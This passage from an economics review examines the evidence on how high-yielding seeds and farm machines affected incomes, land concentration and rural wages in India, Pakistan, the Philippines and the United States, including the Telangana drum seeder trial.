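The Green Revolution more likely than not raised average incomes in the developing world, but the size of the gain is much less certain. Including the oil and diamond countries reduces the estimated effect to just over half of the main estimate. If that smaller effect is correct, a ten-year delay would have reduced GDP per person by roughly 10 percent rather than 17. It is unclear whether open economies lost out. Gollin (2023) acknowledges in *Agricultural Productivity and Structural Transformation* that recent evidence has challenged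 theories of agriculture's role in growth.

### Inside India

Moscona's results for India are more reliable than his comparison of countries because the 271 districts he compared shared one national government, and because the suitability of land for the new wheat, rice and maize predicted actual yields more strongly within India. He used figures for 1961 and 1981. Yields in the districts that later benefited had not risen unusually between 1957 and 1964, before the new seeds arrived.

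Farm wages rose faster in the districts where productivity grew more. He measured wages against the prices of five main grains, so they show how much food a day's work bought. (He states in a footnote that wages were relatively lower in these districts, but this contradicts his table and main text and is probably left over from an earlier draft.) More villages in these districts also had roads, medical centers and middle schools, and more men could read. No district income data exist for those years, so these were the closest measures of rural living standards he could get.

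He also reports that land ownership became more unequal, because the share of farm workers whom the census classed as cultivators rather than laborers fell where productivity rose. But the census counted tenants of private owners as cultivators, so the figure includes many people who didn't own the land they farmed. It also ignores how much land each cultivator had. The farm workforce grew in these districts, and if most of the newcomers were laborers, the cultivators' share would have fallen even if no one lost land. The result is better evidence that a growing share of farm workers lived by wages than that large owners bought out small ones.

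Manufacturing lagged in districts where farm productivity rose more. When a district's farm productivity rose by one standard deviation (a typical gap between districts) more than another's, its farm employment rose by a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other's, and its manufacturing employment fell by a fifth of one. Moscona also found that the effect depended on trade, as it had between countries. In the quarter of districts with the fewest people working in commerce, his rough stand-in for trade, higher yields helped towns grow, but elsewhere they tended to hold towns back.

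The new seeds needed more labor, unlike the soy that Bustos and co-authors studied in Brazil, and this helps explain why workers stayed in the fields. A district is a very open economy that can sell its grain to the rest of India and buy cloth from Bombay, so it is risky to infer national effects from district ones. If the Punjab specialized in wheat and another region could then specialize in textiles, a comparison of districts would show that the Punjab had fewer factories, but not whether India as a whole did.

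### Farmers who got only the lower price

Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin published one of the broadest assessments of the Green Revolution in *Science* in 2003, and Mantell (2003) summarized it for the news site SciDev.Net. They found that the new varieties had increased world food production, lowered food prices and raised average calorie intake. But the benefits were uneven across crops and regions. Some farmers whose yields had not improved lost income, like the neighbor on Cochrane's treadmill, and farmers in less favorable regions such as sub-Saharan Africa did particularly badly. Even so, Evenson and Gollin doubted that any clear alternative could have fed so many more people with less harm to the environment.

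Gollin and colleagues later found a similar price effect. After a crop's first HYV came out, its price fell by about 1.1 percent a year relative to other crops in the same country, or about 20 percent over 20 years. They call the evidence suggestive because they had no prices from before 1966 for wheat, rice and maize, the crops that matter most.

These price losses complicate the 17 percent figure. Gollin and colleagues compared countries that gained a lot from the seeds with countries that gained little, and say their calculations leave out effects through world prices and trade. If cheaper Asian grain lowered the incomes of African farmers, some of the measured gap between Asia and Africa is an African loss rather than an Asian gain, and the total is too high. If cheaper grain mainly helped African cities that imported food, the total is too low. The comparison doesn't show which effect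 was larger.

### What machines added in the United States

Economists have studied the national gains from farm machines less. Steckel and White's *Engines of Growth* compares the actual American economy of 1954 with a hypothetical one whose farms had never mechanized, and estimates that tractors, combines and related equipment had raised GDP by more than 8 percent.

This 8 percent is best compared with the 51 percent loss for a developing world without any Green Revolution, since both are estimates of the difference between having a technology and never having it. The gap is partly because far fewer Americans worked in farming by 1954 than Indians or Indonesians did in 1965, and a technology can do less for an economy when the sector it changes is small. The 51 percent may also be too high. Still, 8 percent is a lot for machines used in one shrinking sector. Presumably much of it came from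 people doing other work who, without the machines, would have had to stay on farms.

The economist David Deming gives these figures for that shift in his newsletter article *What steam power and generative AI have in common*. Between 1930 and 1960, the share of American workers employed in farming fell from 20 percent to 6 percent. Farm output still rose substantially because output per hour of labor rose fourfold, almost 5 percent a year. The number of horses and mules on farms fell from nearly 20 million to fewer than 3 million.

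Tractors account for only part of the gains, since farmers also adopted hybrid corn and used far more fertilizer in those decades. The employment figures alone don't show that machines pushed people off farms, because people were also leaving for factory and office jobs.

The number of farms fell from more than 6.5 million to just over 3 million. Total farmland stayed about the same, so the average farm must have roughly doubled in size, although Deming writes that it nearly tripled. The families who still farm have mostly done well. In 2022 the median income was $95,418 for farm households and $505,833 for those with large farms, compared with $74,580 for all American households. Seasonal migrants, who are typically poor, do much of the work that machines can't, such as picking soft fruit. About half of hired crop workers are in the country without authorization.

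## Did new seeds and tractors concentrate land in fewer hands?

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether the Green Revolution left a few large farmers with most of the land, as critics in the 1970s expected. The critics reasoned that large farmers would plant the new seeds first and could use the early profits to buy out neighbors who were falling behind. Large farmers would also have reason to take land back from tenants, since each hectare now earned more. This reasoning is consistent with Cochrane's treadmill and with rising land values.

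Freebairn (1995), in *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?*, reviewed more than 300 reports published between 1970 and 1989. In about four-fifths of them, the authors concluded that the new seeds made incomes more unequal, between farms or between regions. Western authors usually reached that conclusion, as did authors who wrote general essays or covered several countries. Asian authors who studied particular places in Asia, especially in India and the Philippines, were more likely to conclude that the seeds were not to blame.

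That pattern makes a simple count of studies a poor guide. The essayists may have repeated one another, and case-study researchers may have picked places where the seeds did well. Freebairn also counted conclusions about income. A family can lose land and still earn more, for instance if a son finds a job in town, so his tally is only indirect evidence of who ended up with the land.

Kerr and Kolavalli (1999), in *Impact of Agricultural Research on Poverty Alleviation*, easily found places where small farmers gained as much as large ones and others where only wealthy commercial farmers gained. They thought the outcome depended less on the seeds than on how equal land and income were to begin with and how well markets, roads and public services worked. They also complained that few researchers had acknowledged the other changes happening at the same time, let alone controlled for them.

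### Four ways to measure land concentration

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. They can look at who owns land or at who works it, and the two differ wherever owners rent land out. Average farm size doesn't show how evenly land is divided among farmers. Landlessness is the share of households that own no land.

The usual summary figure is the Gini index, which runs from 0, when every household has the same amount of land, to 1, when one household has all of it. Its value depends heavily on whether the researcher includes the landless. If a share s of households own nothing, then:

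Gini for all households = s + (1 − s) × Gini for owners only

A hypothetical village has ten households and 20 hectares. One landlord owns 10 hectares, five families own 2 hectares each, and four families own nothing. The landlord farms 4 of his hectares himself and rents 2 to each of three of the landless families.

Suppose the five small owners die and each leaves his land to two sons, who set up separate households. The average farm gets smaller, although nobody has bought or sold land. The Gini for owners goes up because there are now more tiny holdings beside the landlord's large one, but the Gini for all households goes down because the landless are a smaller share of households.

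If the landlord had instead bought a tractor, dismissed his three tenants and farmed all 10 hectares, three families would have lost their livelihood, but the ownership figures would not have changed.

| | Farms | Average farm (hectares) | Households owning no land | Gini, owners only | Gini, all households |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 2.2 | 40% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| If sons divide the small farms | 14 | 1.4 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
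| If the landlord evicts his tenants | 6 | 3.3 | 40% | 0.33 | 0.60 |

A researcher working from ownership records would miss the eviction. One who looked only at average farm size might mistake the inheritance for a move toward equality or a sign of growing poverty.

*Evolution of Land Distribution in West Bengal 1967-2004* (Bardhan, Luca and colleagues, 2010) used a household survey from that eastern Indian state and found that land per household fell substantially while inequality within villages rose. Landlessness also rose, unlike in the example. Families were dividing their land, but land was also being sold and people were moving in, and immigrants often arrive with no land. The state's land reforms reduced inequality, but not enough to offset these changes. Someone who saw only that inequality rose as new rice spread could easily have assumed the rice was the cause.

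The same difficulty weakens Moscona's finding that land ownership became more unequal in the Indian districts where yields rose most, because the farm workforce was growing there too.

### Going back to the villages of North Arcot

One of the best-known tests of the critics' claims took place in North Arcot, a rice and groundnut district in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu. A team from Cambridge and Madras universities surveyed households in 11 villages in 1973–74 and found high-yielding varieties on only about 13 percent of the rice land, compared with 39 percent in official statistics. The International Food Policy Research Institute and Tamil Nadu Agricultural University sent a second team to the same villages in 1982–83, when the new seeds covered over 90 percent of the rice land. Hazell and Ramasamy (1991) report the results in *The Green Revolution Reconsidered*.

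When the second team visited, a long drought had emptied the wells and village reservoirs, and farmers had planted only about half the usual area of rice. The researchers returned the following year but had money for only five villages, and they chose the five that the drought had hit hardest. Most of their before-and-after comparisons therefore cover the villages with the least reliable water, which probably gained least from the seeds.

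In those five villages, land seemed to move toward the larger farms. The average size of farms of more than a hectare grew 63 percent, from 1.48 hectares to 2.41, while that of farms of a hectare or less shrank 14 percent, from 0.64 hectares to 0.55. These figures cover all the land a family worked, including any it didn't own.

Hazell and Ramasamy warn against applying this result to the whole district, and there is reason for caution even in the five villages. The 1973–74 sample there had too few farms larger than a hectare (25 percent, compared with about 42 percent in complete listings of the villages' households), and the 1983–84 sample had too many (67 percent, compared with about 48 percent). Reporting small and large farms separately, as the researchers did, helps a lot, but the 1973–74 average for large farms still depends on a quarter of an already small sample. Across all 11 villages,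 between 1973–74 and the drought year, small farms hardly changed in size and large ones grew by about 11 percent. The true change was probably closer to this modest growth than to the 63 percent.

Incomes fit the critics' story even less well. In 1973–74, large farms in the five villages harvested about 2.5 tons of rice per hectare and small farms 1.8 tons, because the large farms had adopted the new seeds first. Ten years later the small farms were ahead, with 2.8 tons to 2.2. After inflation, family incomes rose by 90 percent on small rice farms, 18 percent on large ones, and 125 percent among landless laborers.

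Differences in rainfall exaggerate these gains, because rain was about 35 percent below average in the first year and 15 percent above average in the last. Hazell and Ramasamy used a model of the regional economy to estimate the effect of the seeds in normal weather, and found that farmers and landless laborers both gained about 30 percent. Still, small farmers did at least as well as large ones with or without this adjustment, which is hard to reconcile with large farmers buying out failing neighbors.

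However, the survey would have missed any families that lost their land and left, because the researchers drew new samples of households instead of following the same ones. Families that lost their land and stayed would have been counted among the landless, whose incomes rose. The anthropologist John Harriss did fieldwork in the area in 1972–73 and 1983–84 and largely agreed with the survey's results. He also noticed that people moving away had helped to limit the number of landless laborers.

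The critics' predictions were also unlikely to come true in North Arcot. About 86 percent of the district's farms covered 2 hectares or less in 1979. Most farmers owned their land and sharecropping was rare, so there were few tenants to evict. Nearly everyone still plowed with bullocks. The study region had 529 four-wheel tractors in 1982, and Hazell and Ramasamy doubted that the number would grow much, because the farms were so small.

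Researchers returned to the area until 2014, and *The Green Revolution and Poverty in Northern Tamil Nadu* (2020) brings together the five rounds of study. The last round covered only one of the original 11 villages. This loss of coverage matters because land can take decades to change hands, and a ten-year gap may be too short to show the change.

### What newer Indian evidence adds

Economists have recently gone back to the question with data on the whole of India. Their results seem to conflict.

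Farms usually get bigger as a country develops, but Dwyer (2024) notes in *Farming on the Margin* that the average Indian farm has shrunk markedly since the 1960s. To test whether the new seeds were responsible, Dwyer used a version of a shift-share instrument, which typically predicts each district's adoption from its initial conditions and the wider spread of the technology. Where adoption was higher, there were many more very small farms. The number of large farms and the total amount of farmland didn't change, so the average farm was smaller.

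Dwyer's explanation is that many farmers have no formal title to their land. In a model of untitled land, rising productivity leads small farmers to divide their land further but does not change large holdings. Presumably, the new seeds allowed a smaller plot to support a family, so a son had more reason to stay and claim his share.

Dwyer also simulated the seeds' effect on India as a whole and found that they reduced the number of small farms nationally, even though they can increase it in the districts that adopt them. Without the new seeds, food would have cost more, and the higher price would have kept even more people on tiny farms. A comparison between districts cannot detect this effect because all of them sell into roughly the same market. The national result depends on the accuracy of the model.

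*The Green Revolution and Rural Inequality* (Bevis, 2024) reports that high-yielding varieties seem to have made both land ownership and rural incomes in India more unequal. Bevis described this as early work and was still exploring the mechanisms, so the finding is tentative.

*Did the Green Revolution Help Some Farmers More Than Others?* (Batabyal, 2025) summarizes research based on a survey that followed about 5,000 Indian farm households in 1971, 1982 and 1999. In districts that had adopted more of the new seeds, farms of less than a hectare were less likely to grow into medium-sized farms, and farms of one to two hectares were no more likely to move up than those elsewhere.

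All of these could be true at once. If small farms keep splitting while large ones stay intact, there will be more very small farms but no additional large ones, and few of the smallest farms will grow. Land inequality among owners will rise even if no large farmer buys land, as it does in the imaginary village when the sons inherit. The critics would then have been right that inequality rose, but wrong about how. The largest farms may also have gained land without becoming more numerous, which a count of farms would not show.

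In 1971 and 1982, smaller farms in the survey earned more per acre than larger ones. This pattern is common in poor countries and gives small farms some protection, because a family that gets more out of a field can afford to pay more for it. By 1999, the largest farms had closed much of the gap, and farms of around two hectares did worst. This is the most worrying result for small farmers, because large farms have more reason to expand if they can earn as much per acre as small ones. The change was sharper in districts with more high-yielding varieties, where large farms had hired more workers and bought more machinery and irrigation equipment than medium-sized farms had. The comparison is between districts within the same state and year, which removes many other influences but doesn't rule out the possibility that districts with better water attracted both the seeds and the machines.

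The best current figures come from *Land Inequality in India* (Bharti, Blakeslee and Malik, 2026), which uses land ownership records covering 650 million people in 270,000 villages. In the average village, 46 percent of households own no land, and the largest owner holds 12.4 percent of it. The Gini is 0.71 for all households but only 0.46 for those who own land. The formula above gives almost exactly the same total (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.71). Even if every landowner in such a village had an equal plot, landlessness alone would keep the Gini for all households at 0.46.

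Bharti and colleagues also found that land is more unequally distributed in villages with better farmland. In these villages, owners of more than 10 hectares hold a larger share of the land, there are fewer small farms, and more families own no land. The records cover only one point in time, so they can't establish whether the new seeds, which did best on good land, caused this inequality, as critics argue. It may have existed long before 1965.

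A sharper test compares villages inside and outside "command areas," the land that irrigation schemes are meant to water. Being inside one raises the Gini by only about 0.01. The Gini is 0.03 to 0.04 higher in villages where the British collected land tax through landlords, and 0.02 to 0.03 lower in the old princely states, which Indian royal families ran. The colonial land system therefore seems to have affected inequality more than irrigation has. Because the new seeds needed reliable water, this is some evidence against their having a large effect, although many farmers outside the schemes have wells, which may hide part of the difference. Soil, history and access to markets together explain only 18 percent of the variation between villages.

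In India's dry tropics, too, Walker, Singh and Ballabh found that village land ownership had not become appreciably more concentrated since 1950, and had become more equal in the villages that started out most unequal. More households had gained land than had lost it, and most of the gainers bought it with their own savings. The result would be skewed if people who lost land had moved away, but the researchers found that the few household heads who left after 1975 had not left because they lost land. These villages had less irrigation than the heartland of the Green Revolution, so they are weak evidence about what happened there.

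### Tractors and tenants in Pakistan

The evidence that tractors concentrated land is stronger than the evidence for seeds, and much of it comes from Pakistan's Punjab province, where the World Bank financed loans for large tractors in the late 1960s. McInerney and Donaldson surveyed farms that had bought these tractors and reported in *The Consequences of Farm Tractors in Pakistan* (1975) that the average farm had more than doubled in size. Owners took back land from tenants, rented more from other owners and bought some. Labor per acre fell by about 40 percent.

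These numbers come from comparing the same farms before and after they bought tractors. Farmers who already planned to expand were probably the most likely to apply for a tractor loan. The new wheat and private wells were also spreading through Punjab at the time, and both made it more profitable for an owner to farm the land himself. Without a group of similar farms that didn't buy tractors, it is impossible to say how much of the change the tractors caused.

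In his doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, *Farm Mechanization and Agricultural Development*, Ahmad (1972) compared Punjab farms that used tractors with farms that used bullocks in areas with similar irrigation and crops. He too found that landlords had ejected tenants on a large scale after buying tractors, and had bought and rented more land.

But tubewells, deep wells for pumping groundwater, had very similar effects on tenants and farm size. Ahmad suggested that landlords would evict tenants whenever something made the land more productive or let the landlords manage more of it themselves.

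As a hypothetical example, suppose an acre yields a crop worth 600 rupees and a sharecropper gives the landlord half. The landlord gets 300 rupees for very little effort. Farming the acre himself with bullocks and hired workers would cost 350 rupees and leave him only 250, so he keeps the tenant. If a tractor cuts his costs to 250 rupees, he can make 350 by farming the acre himself, so he evicts the tenant. A well and better seed can have the same result without a tractor. If they raise the value of the harvest to 900 rupees and the cost of farming it himself to 400, the landlord gets 450 with a tenant and 500 without one.

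The example also shows why tenants were more exposed than small owners. Rising land values make a small owner richer, but they can cause a sharecropper with no secure lease to lose his farm.

Ahmad's other results make it harder to defend the evictions as a necessary part of progress. Tractors did not noticeably raise yields, partly because owners lacked the right implements and had not changed their other methods. Their main benefit was letting farmers grow more crops in a year, which required extra water. Ahmad estimated that a tractor on a 50-acre farm with only canal irrigation returned 3 percent a year on the money invested, so a landlord there could evict his tenants for little financial gain. With a tubewell as well, in the wheat and cotton area, the return was 46 percent, or 32 percent when he valued crops and equipment at world prices.

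Chaudhry (1982), in *Green Revolution and Redistribution of Rural Incomes*, rejected the idea that Pakistan's land had become more concentrated. Using farm censuses, he found that the largest 10 percent of farms covered 46 percent of the land in 1960 and 41 percent in 1972, while the share of the smallest 20 percent rose from 1.4 to 3.0 percent. He argued that large farmers had tried to expand, but that the average size of farms of more than 50 acres had fallen from 112.5 to 100 acres.

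Chaudhry's figures need careful reading because a tenant who loses his land and becomes a laborer drops out of a farm census. Chaudhry reported that the number of small farms, and the land they covered, had fallen substantially, while the average small farm had grown from 4.1 acres to 5.8. He thought some small farmers had moved up to medium-sized farms and others had taken other jobs and sold or rented out their land. But the figures would look the same if landlords had evicted their smallest tenants. He also cautioned that the two censuses might not be strictly comparable.

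The national and local evidence may not conflict. In 1972, farms of more than 50 acres owned 53 percent of Pakistan's tractors, while farms of less than 12.5 acres, which were two-thirds of all farms, owned 9 percent. Evictions could have been severe on the farms that bought tractors but too few to outweigh other changes in landholding across the country. Small farmers could also hire a tractor and driver, and Chaudhry thought this was one reason they had kept up with larger farms. Ahmad and the World Bank researchers give good reason to think that many tenants lost their farms because of tractors, but neither study can show that tractors concentrated land in fewer hands nationwide.

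### Tractors and farm size in the United States

A tractor costs about the same to own whether it works 50 acres or 150, so larger farms have more reason to buy one. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Rhode (2000) asked whether tractors also made farms larger. They estimated both effects together, using a pair of equations, because an ordinary comparison would show only that big farms and tractors tend to go together. They found that larger farm size increased tractor adoption and that tractor adoption increased farm size.

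Suppose a tractor costs $300 a year to own and saves $3 an acre compared with horses. It pays for itself on any farm of more than 100 acres. A farmer with 80 acres would lose $60 a year by buying one, but if he also rented 40 acres from a retiring neighbor, he would gain $60. With the tractor, he can work each extra acre for $3 less than a neighbor with horses, so he can outbid that neighbor for the next field that becomes available. The gap between larger and smaller farms widens, and the smaller ones find it harder to get enough land to justify a tractor.

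Olmstead and Rhode describe a long period when many farmers kept both horses and a tractor. That weakened the feedback, because farmers who still had to feed horses saved less per acre and needed more acres to break even. The general-purpose tractors of the 1930s should have lowered the break-even acreage, and they also let one family farm much more land.

The US Department of Agriculture's count of American farms fell from about 6.5 million in 1930 to just under 4 million in 1960, a smaller drop than Deming's figures imply. Tractors contributed to the decline, but how much is less clear. Total farmland changed much less, so most of the growth in average farm size had to come from land that other families gave up. Tractors gave the remaining farmers a reason to want that land and the ability to work it. Many of the families who left had their own reasons, including better pay in town.

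The main difference between the United States and India was the change in the number of farming families. When the amount of land is fixed, average farm size depends on how many families farm it. In the United States, that number fell by about 40 percent in thirty years. In India, sons went on dividing their fathers' fields, so the average farm shrank during decades of rising yields.

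## What happened to farm workers' wages?

High-yielding seeds generally increased the amount of work available to farm workers, while machines generally reduced it. How much wages rose or fell depended mostly on whether workers could find other work or move to where there was work. The evidence on machines is stronger because it includes two large randomized trials in southern India, whereas the evidence on seeds comes largely from comparing villages after the seeds had spread.

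### Did migration spread the gains from the seeds?

*Modern Rice Technology and Income Distribution in Asia* (1994) collects studies of rice villages in seven countries, coordinated by the economists Cristina David and Keijiro Otsuka. Farmers with reliable water planted high-yielding varieties (HYVs) and needed more workers. People from drier places moved there to take the jobs, so wages in the two kinds of village largely evened out. Income from land did not even out, because land can't be moved to where irrigation is better.

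If this is right, landless laborers gained even where the seeds wouldn't grow, while farmers there paid more for hired labor and got a lower price for their rice.

In *Modern rice technology and regional wage differentials in the Philippines*, Otsuka, Cordova and David (1990) had already tested the idea by comparing rice villages with good and bad growing conditions. They were responding to a common fear that the seeds would widen the gap between regions. The villages that had adopted more of the new rice in the 1970s had also grown faster in population, but by 1986 their wages were no higher than elsewhere. Otsuka and his colleagues concluded that workers had moved toward the new jobs until pay was about the same everywhere.

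That conclusion is plausible, but equal wages don't prove it. Suppose two districts have the same number of laborers and the same wage, and new seeds raise the demand for labor by 20 percent in the irrigated district but not in the dry one. With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 1, the wage in the irrigated district rises by about 13 percent if nobody can move. If people move freely, demand across the combined labor market rises by 10 percent, and wages rise by about 7 percent in both districts. But if both districts have so many underemployed people that farmers can hire all the extra workers they want at the old wage, wages don't rise in either. Equal wages are therefore consistent with both free movement and underemployment, although laborers' daily pay rises only in the first of these two cases.

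The population figures help a little, since they suggest that people did move. But people might have moved to get more days of work at the same wage. Good irrigation could also have attracted settlers even without the seeds, and crowded villages had more reason to plant a crop that needs a lot of labor.

Village comparisons like this one can therefore show that workers in adopting villages didn't end up better paid than workers elsewhere, but not how much better off laborers were than if nobody had planted the seeds. Finding the same pattern in seven countries makes it less likely to be specific to the Philippines, but all those comparisons have the same limitation. Migration also seems to have been less complete in India, where Moscona found that farm wages rose faster in the districts whose productivity grew more.

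### Wages after the seeds had spread

*Income distribution in rice-growing villages during the post-Green Revolution periods* (Estudillo, Quisumbing and Otsuka, 2001) follows households in five Philippine villages between 1985 and 1998. In 1985, all the surveyed farmers in the two Central Luzon villages already grew modern rice, as did about three-quarters of those in the three villages on the island of Panay.

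Daily wages for plowing and transplanting, measured by how much rice they would buy, rose to 1.5 to 2 times their 1985 level, even though farmers were using less labor. The work needed for a hectare of wet-season rice fell from 79 days to 55 in Central Luzon and from 54 to 43 on Panay. Estudillo and colleagues found nothing in farming that would have pushed wages up. They attribute the rise to the growth of jobs outside farming as the Philippine economy recovered in the 1990s. Rice was also getting cheaper, so wages would have risen less if measured against everything a family buys.

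The researchers concluded that landless families were no worse off, because hired workers' share of the value of the rice crop rose from 14 to 21 percent in Central Luzon and from 19 to 31 percent on Panay. But men and women did not share equally in this. Judging by the researchers' figures for who did the work, hired men in Central Luzon worked about 30 days per hectare in 1985 and 29 in 1998, while hired women's days fell from about 17 to 11. On Panay, hired men stayed at about 27 days, while hired women went from about 8 days to 1, so even a doubled daily wage would have left the women earning less per hectare.

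A 1998 drought on Panay probably exaggerates the fall there. But farmers in both places were also switching from transplanting seedlings to scattering seed directly on the field, and using herbicide instead of weeding by hand. Women did much of the transplanting and hand weeding across Asia.

### The drum seeder trial

Brownstone (2025), in *Labor Market Effects of Agricultural Mechanization*, tested what happens to pay when a machine replaces transplanting rice by hand. He worked with the government of Telangana, a state in southern India, on a plastic drum seeder, which a farmer rolls across a damp, level field to drop rice seed in rows. Transplanting by hand takes about ten days of work per acre and accounts for a fifth of the cost of growing rice.

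The drum seeder is cheap and more than a decade old, but few farmers in the area used it. It changes how they have to level, water and weed the field, so they need training at several points in the season. The shops that rent out tractors don't provide training, and government trainers had no machines to offer. Under the program, village governments got drum seeders to rent out for 250 rupees (about $3) a day, and the state's agricultural officers promoted them and taught farmers how to use them.

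Brownstone randomly chose 205 villages for the program and left 137 others as a comparison group. He chose whole villages because women in Telangana rarely transplant outside their own village, so each village is close to a separate labor market. He then surveyed about 2,200 farmers and 1,400 women workers about the main rice season of 2023.

The area under drum seeding rose from about 14 to 50 acres per village, which was still a small part of the crop. The share of farmers using drum seeders rose from 1 percent to only about 4 percent. Farmers with more land or more education were the most likely to try them. The table gives the other main results.

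| | Comparison villages | Effect of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Days of hired women's work per acre | 9.6 | −7% |
| Pay for transplanting an acre | 5,777 rupees | −6% |
| Pay for a day's transplanting | 557 rupees | −3% |
| Profit per acre of rice | $216 | +8 to 9% |
| Profit per acre, all crops | $247 | +6% |

Brownstone prefers to measure pay per acre because that rate covers a fixed amount of work, while a daily wage can change when farmers hire faster or slower workers. But only 418 farmers reported a per-acre rate, and the true fall in that rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent. More than twice as many reported a daily wage, which fell half as much.

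The headline profit figure is 8 percent in an earlier draft, Brownstone (2024), and 6 percent in the January 2025 draft because the older figure is for rice alone and the newer one covers all crops. The results hardly changed between the drafts.

The 7 percent fall in work is larger than the spread of the machines can easily explain. The average farmer in a program village drum-seeded only 0.11 acres more than the average farmer elsewhere, out of about 3.3 acres of rice. At ten days an acre, that should have cut the work by about 3.5 percent. The difference between 3.5 and 7 percent is within the survey's margin of error, so the real loss of work may have been closer to half the reported figure. In that case, wages were more sensitive to lost work than Brownstone estimates.

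### Why women bore the loss

Few women had work options outside their village. Men in these villages travel for work, but only 2.5 percent of the women worked elsewhere during the season. When farmers needed fewer transplanters, the same women competed for the remaining work. Lower wages did not lead farmers to hire more of them, because transplanting an acre takes about the same number of days at any wage. Under the wage formula, only the workers' willingness to stop working at lower pay could then limit the fall in wages.

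Transplanting also has a short season. Farmers have to plant the seedlings soon after they are ready, and if everyone wants workers in the same week, some pay far above the usual rate. Brownstone compared transplanting with weeding, which the same women do in the same fields but at more flexible times. The typical wage was the same for both jobs, but only transplanting had the very high payments, and the program made those rarer. In a Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Steven Brownstone on Agricultural Subsidies, Mechanization, and Historical Land and Labor Institutions*, he suggested describing the result as "not wages going down, but wages failing to rise."

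This is a fair description of a place where transplanting wages had risen nearly 45 percent after inflation in ten years, probably because irrigation had spread and farmers were growing much more rice. Women who relied on those few well-paid weeks would find it less comforting. Village leaders had expected the seeders not to harm transplanters because there was a "labor shortage," but Brownstone points out that the farmers meant a shortage at the wage they were used to paying.

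India's rural workfare program, the National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme, is supposed to offer paid manual work all year, but it often has little to offer in the busiest farming weeks. Brownstone says that transplanters in program villages went without about two more days of workfare in a fortnight than they would have otherwise. The estimates in his table add up to a smaller rise of about 0.8 days, when the average shortfall in comparison villages was between four and five. The two-day figure is the difference between the program's effect on transplanters and its effect on other women, whose unmet demand for workfare fell by about 1.1 days.

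Brownstone's finding about husbands needs the same correction. In comparison villages, about half the women said their husbands would let them work outside the village. The program lowered that share by 10 percentage points among women who didn't regularly transplant, but by only about 1 point among those who did. He thinks husbands became more willing to let their wives look for work outside the village when their wives' wages fell. But it seems that transplanters' husbands hardly changed their minds, while husbands in other families, some of which had higher farm profits, became stricter. The program had no clear effect on how many women worked outside the village, though one season is a short time to find a new job.

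### Why farmers who didn't adopt gained anyway

Farmers in a village competed to hire the same transplanters on the same days, so when some farmers stopped hiring, the rest paid less. Farmers who had never used a drum seeder saved about 336 rupees ($4) per acre when they paid for transplanting by the acre. Farmers who still transplanted spent 7 percent less on hired labor than farmers in comparison villages. That comparison isn't strictly experimental, because farmers chose whether to adopt the seeder. But average spending on hired labor fell by 10 percent across all farmers, and the 4 percent who adopted couldn't account for that drop alone, even if they had stopped hiring labor entirely.

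Non-adopters on Cochrane's treadmill lost income because new technology lowered the price of what they sold, whereas in Telangana it lowered the price of something they bought. The government buys much of the state's rice, and Brownstone found no sign that the program changed the price of rice.

Cheaper labor accounts for less than half of the roughly $20 rise in rice profit. Labor cost roughly 7,300 rupees an acre in comparison villages, so a 10 percent saving is worth about $9. Most of the rest came from revenue that was about 3 percent higher. Brownstone suggests that farmers may have spent some of their savings on better seed, or leveled their fields more carefully. The revenue figure is shaky, and less reliable than the labor saving, because many farmers couldn't remember their sale price. Brownstone filled in the typical price for their district instead.

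More than half of the women laborers in these districts come from households that own land, so the same family might save on hired transplanters but lose the wages of a daughter who transplants for others. Brownstone combined the changes in profits, wages and days of work, and estimated that the poorest fifth of households lost income while the largest landowners gained the most.

### How lower wages slow the machines

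In Brownstone's model, the cost of switching to the drum seeder is the same for farms of every size. This is a reasonable simplification, since the rent is small and the main obstacles are learning the method and risking a bad harvest. The saving grows with acreage, as it did with tractors.

The model implies that switching to the seeder costs a farmer the equivalent of roughly 40,000 rupees. At ten days an acre and 557 rupees a day, transplanting costs 5,570 rupees an acre, so switching is worthwhile only on farms larger than about 7.2 acres. If the first farmers to switch push the wage down to 522 rupees, the threshold rises to about 7.7 acres. Because the model assumes that farm sizes are spread evenly between 1 and 8 acres, the share of farms that would switch falls from about 12 percent to 5 percent.

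Brownstone used the model to simulate the same program in two different labor markets. In one, public workfare hires half of the displaced transplanters. In the other, women can change jobs more easily, for example because free buses run to nearby villages.

| | As in the trial | Workfare hires half the displaced | Easier job changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers using drum seeders | 3.4% | 4.4% | 9.1% |
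| Fall in transplanting wage | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| Rise in total output per worker | 5.2% | 2.3% | 18.6% |

Both policies protect wages, which keeps the machine worth renting, so more farmers adopt it. In Brownstone's model, workfare does less for total output because he assumes that people on it produce nothing, which is a strong assumption since workfare can build roads or dig ponds. He values the new work of women who change jobs at the transplanting wage, even if that work is housework.

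The simulated results for easier job changes are too favorable. Brownstone describes this simulation as a 20 percent change in how strongly wages respond to lost work, but his results imply a much larger one. In the simulation of the actual trial, farmers use about 4 percent less labor and the wage falls by 6.3 percent. With easier job changes, they use about 12 percent less labor and the wage falls by only 1.7 percent. The wage therefore falls less than a tenth as much for each day of work lost as it does in the trial simulation. This describes a village where lost farm work hardly affects pay, and creating those conditions would take far more than a bus service.

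The October 2024 draft also simulates both policies, and there their effects are almost equal. Adoption reaches 15 percent with stronger workfare and 16 percent with easier job changes, compared with 11.6 percent without either. The results point in the same direction in both drafts and make economic sense, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on how he set up the model.

### When a plow replaces weeders

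Caunedo and Kala (2021), in *Mechanizing Agriculture*, ran a trial in the neighboring state of Karnataka with about 7,100 farmers in 190 villages. Farmers could win vouchers for renting farm machinery through scratch cards, each voucher worth about two hours' use for a small farm. Voucher holders were 30 percentage points more likely to rent from the company that ran the scheme, and they used machines for an extra 1.4 hours per acre, almost entirely to prepare the land before planting.

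Hired women worked 4.4 fewer days per acre, from a base of 38, and nearly all of the loss came after the land had been prepared. Hired men's work didn't clearly change. Caunedo and Kala think the main reason is that deep, repeated plowing leaves fewer weeds, and weeding is mostly women's work. It also puts the crop in straighter rows, which makes workers easier to supervise. The machine didn't do the weeding, so counting only the work it took over directly would miss most of the harm.

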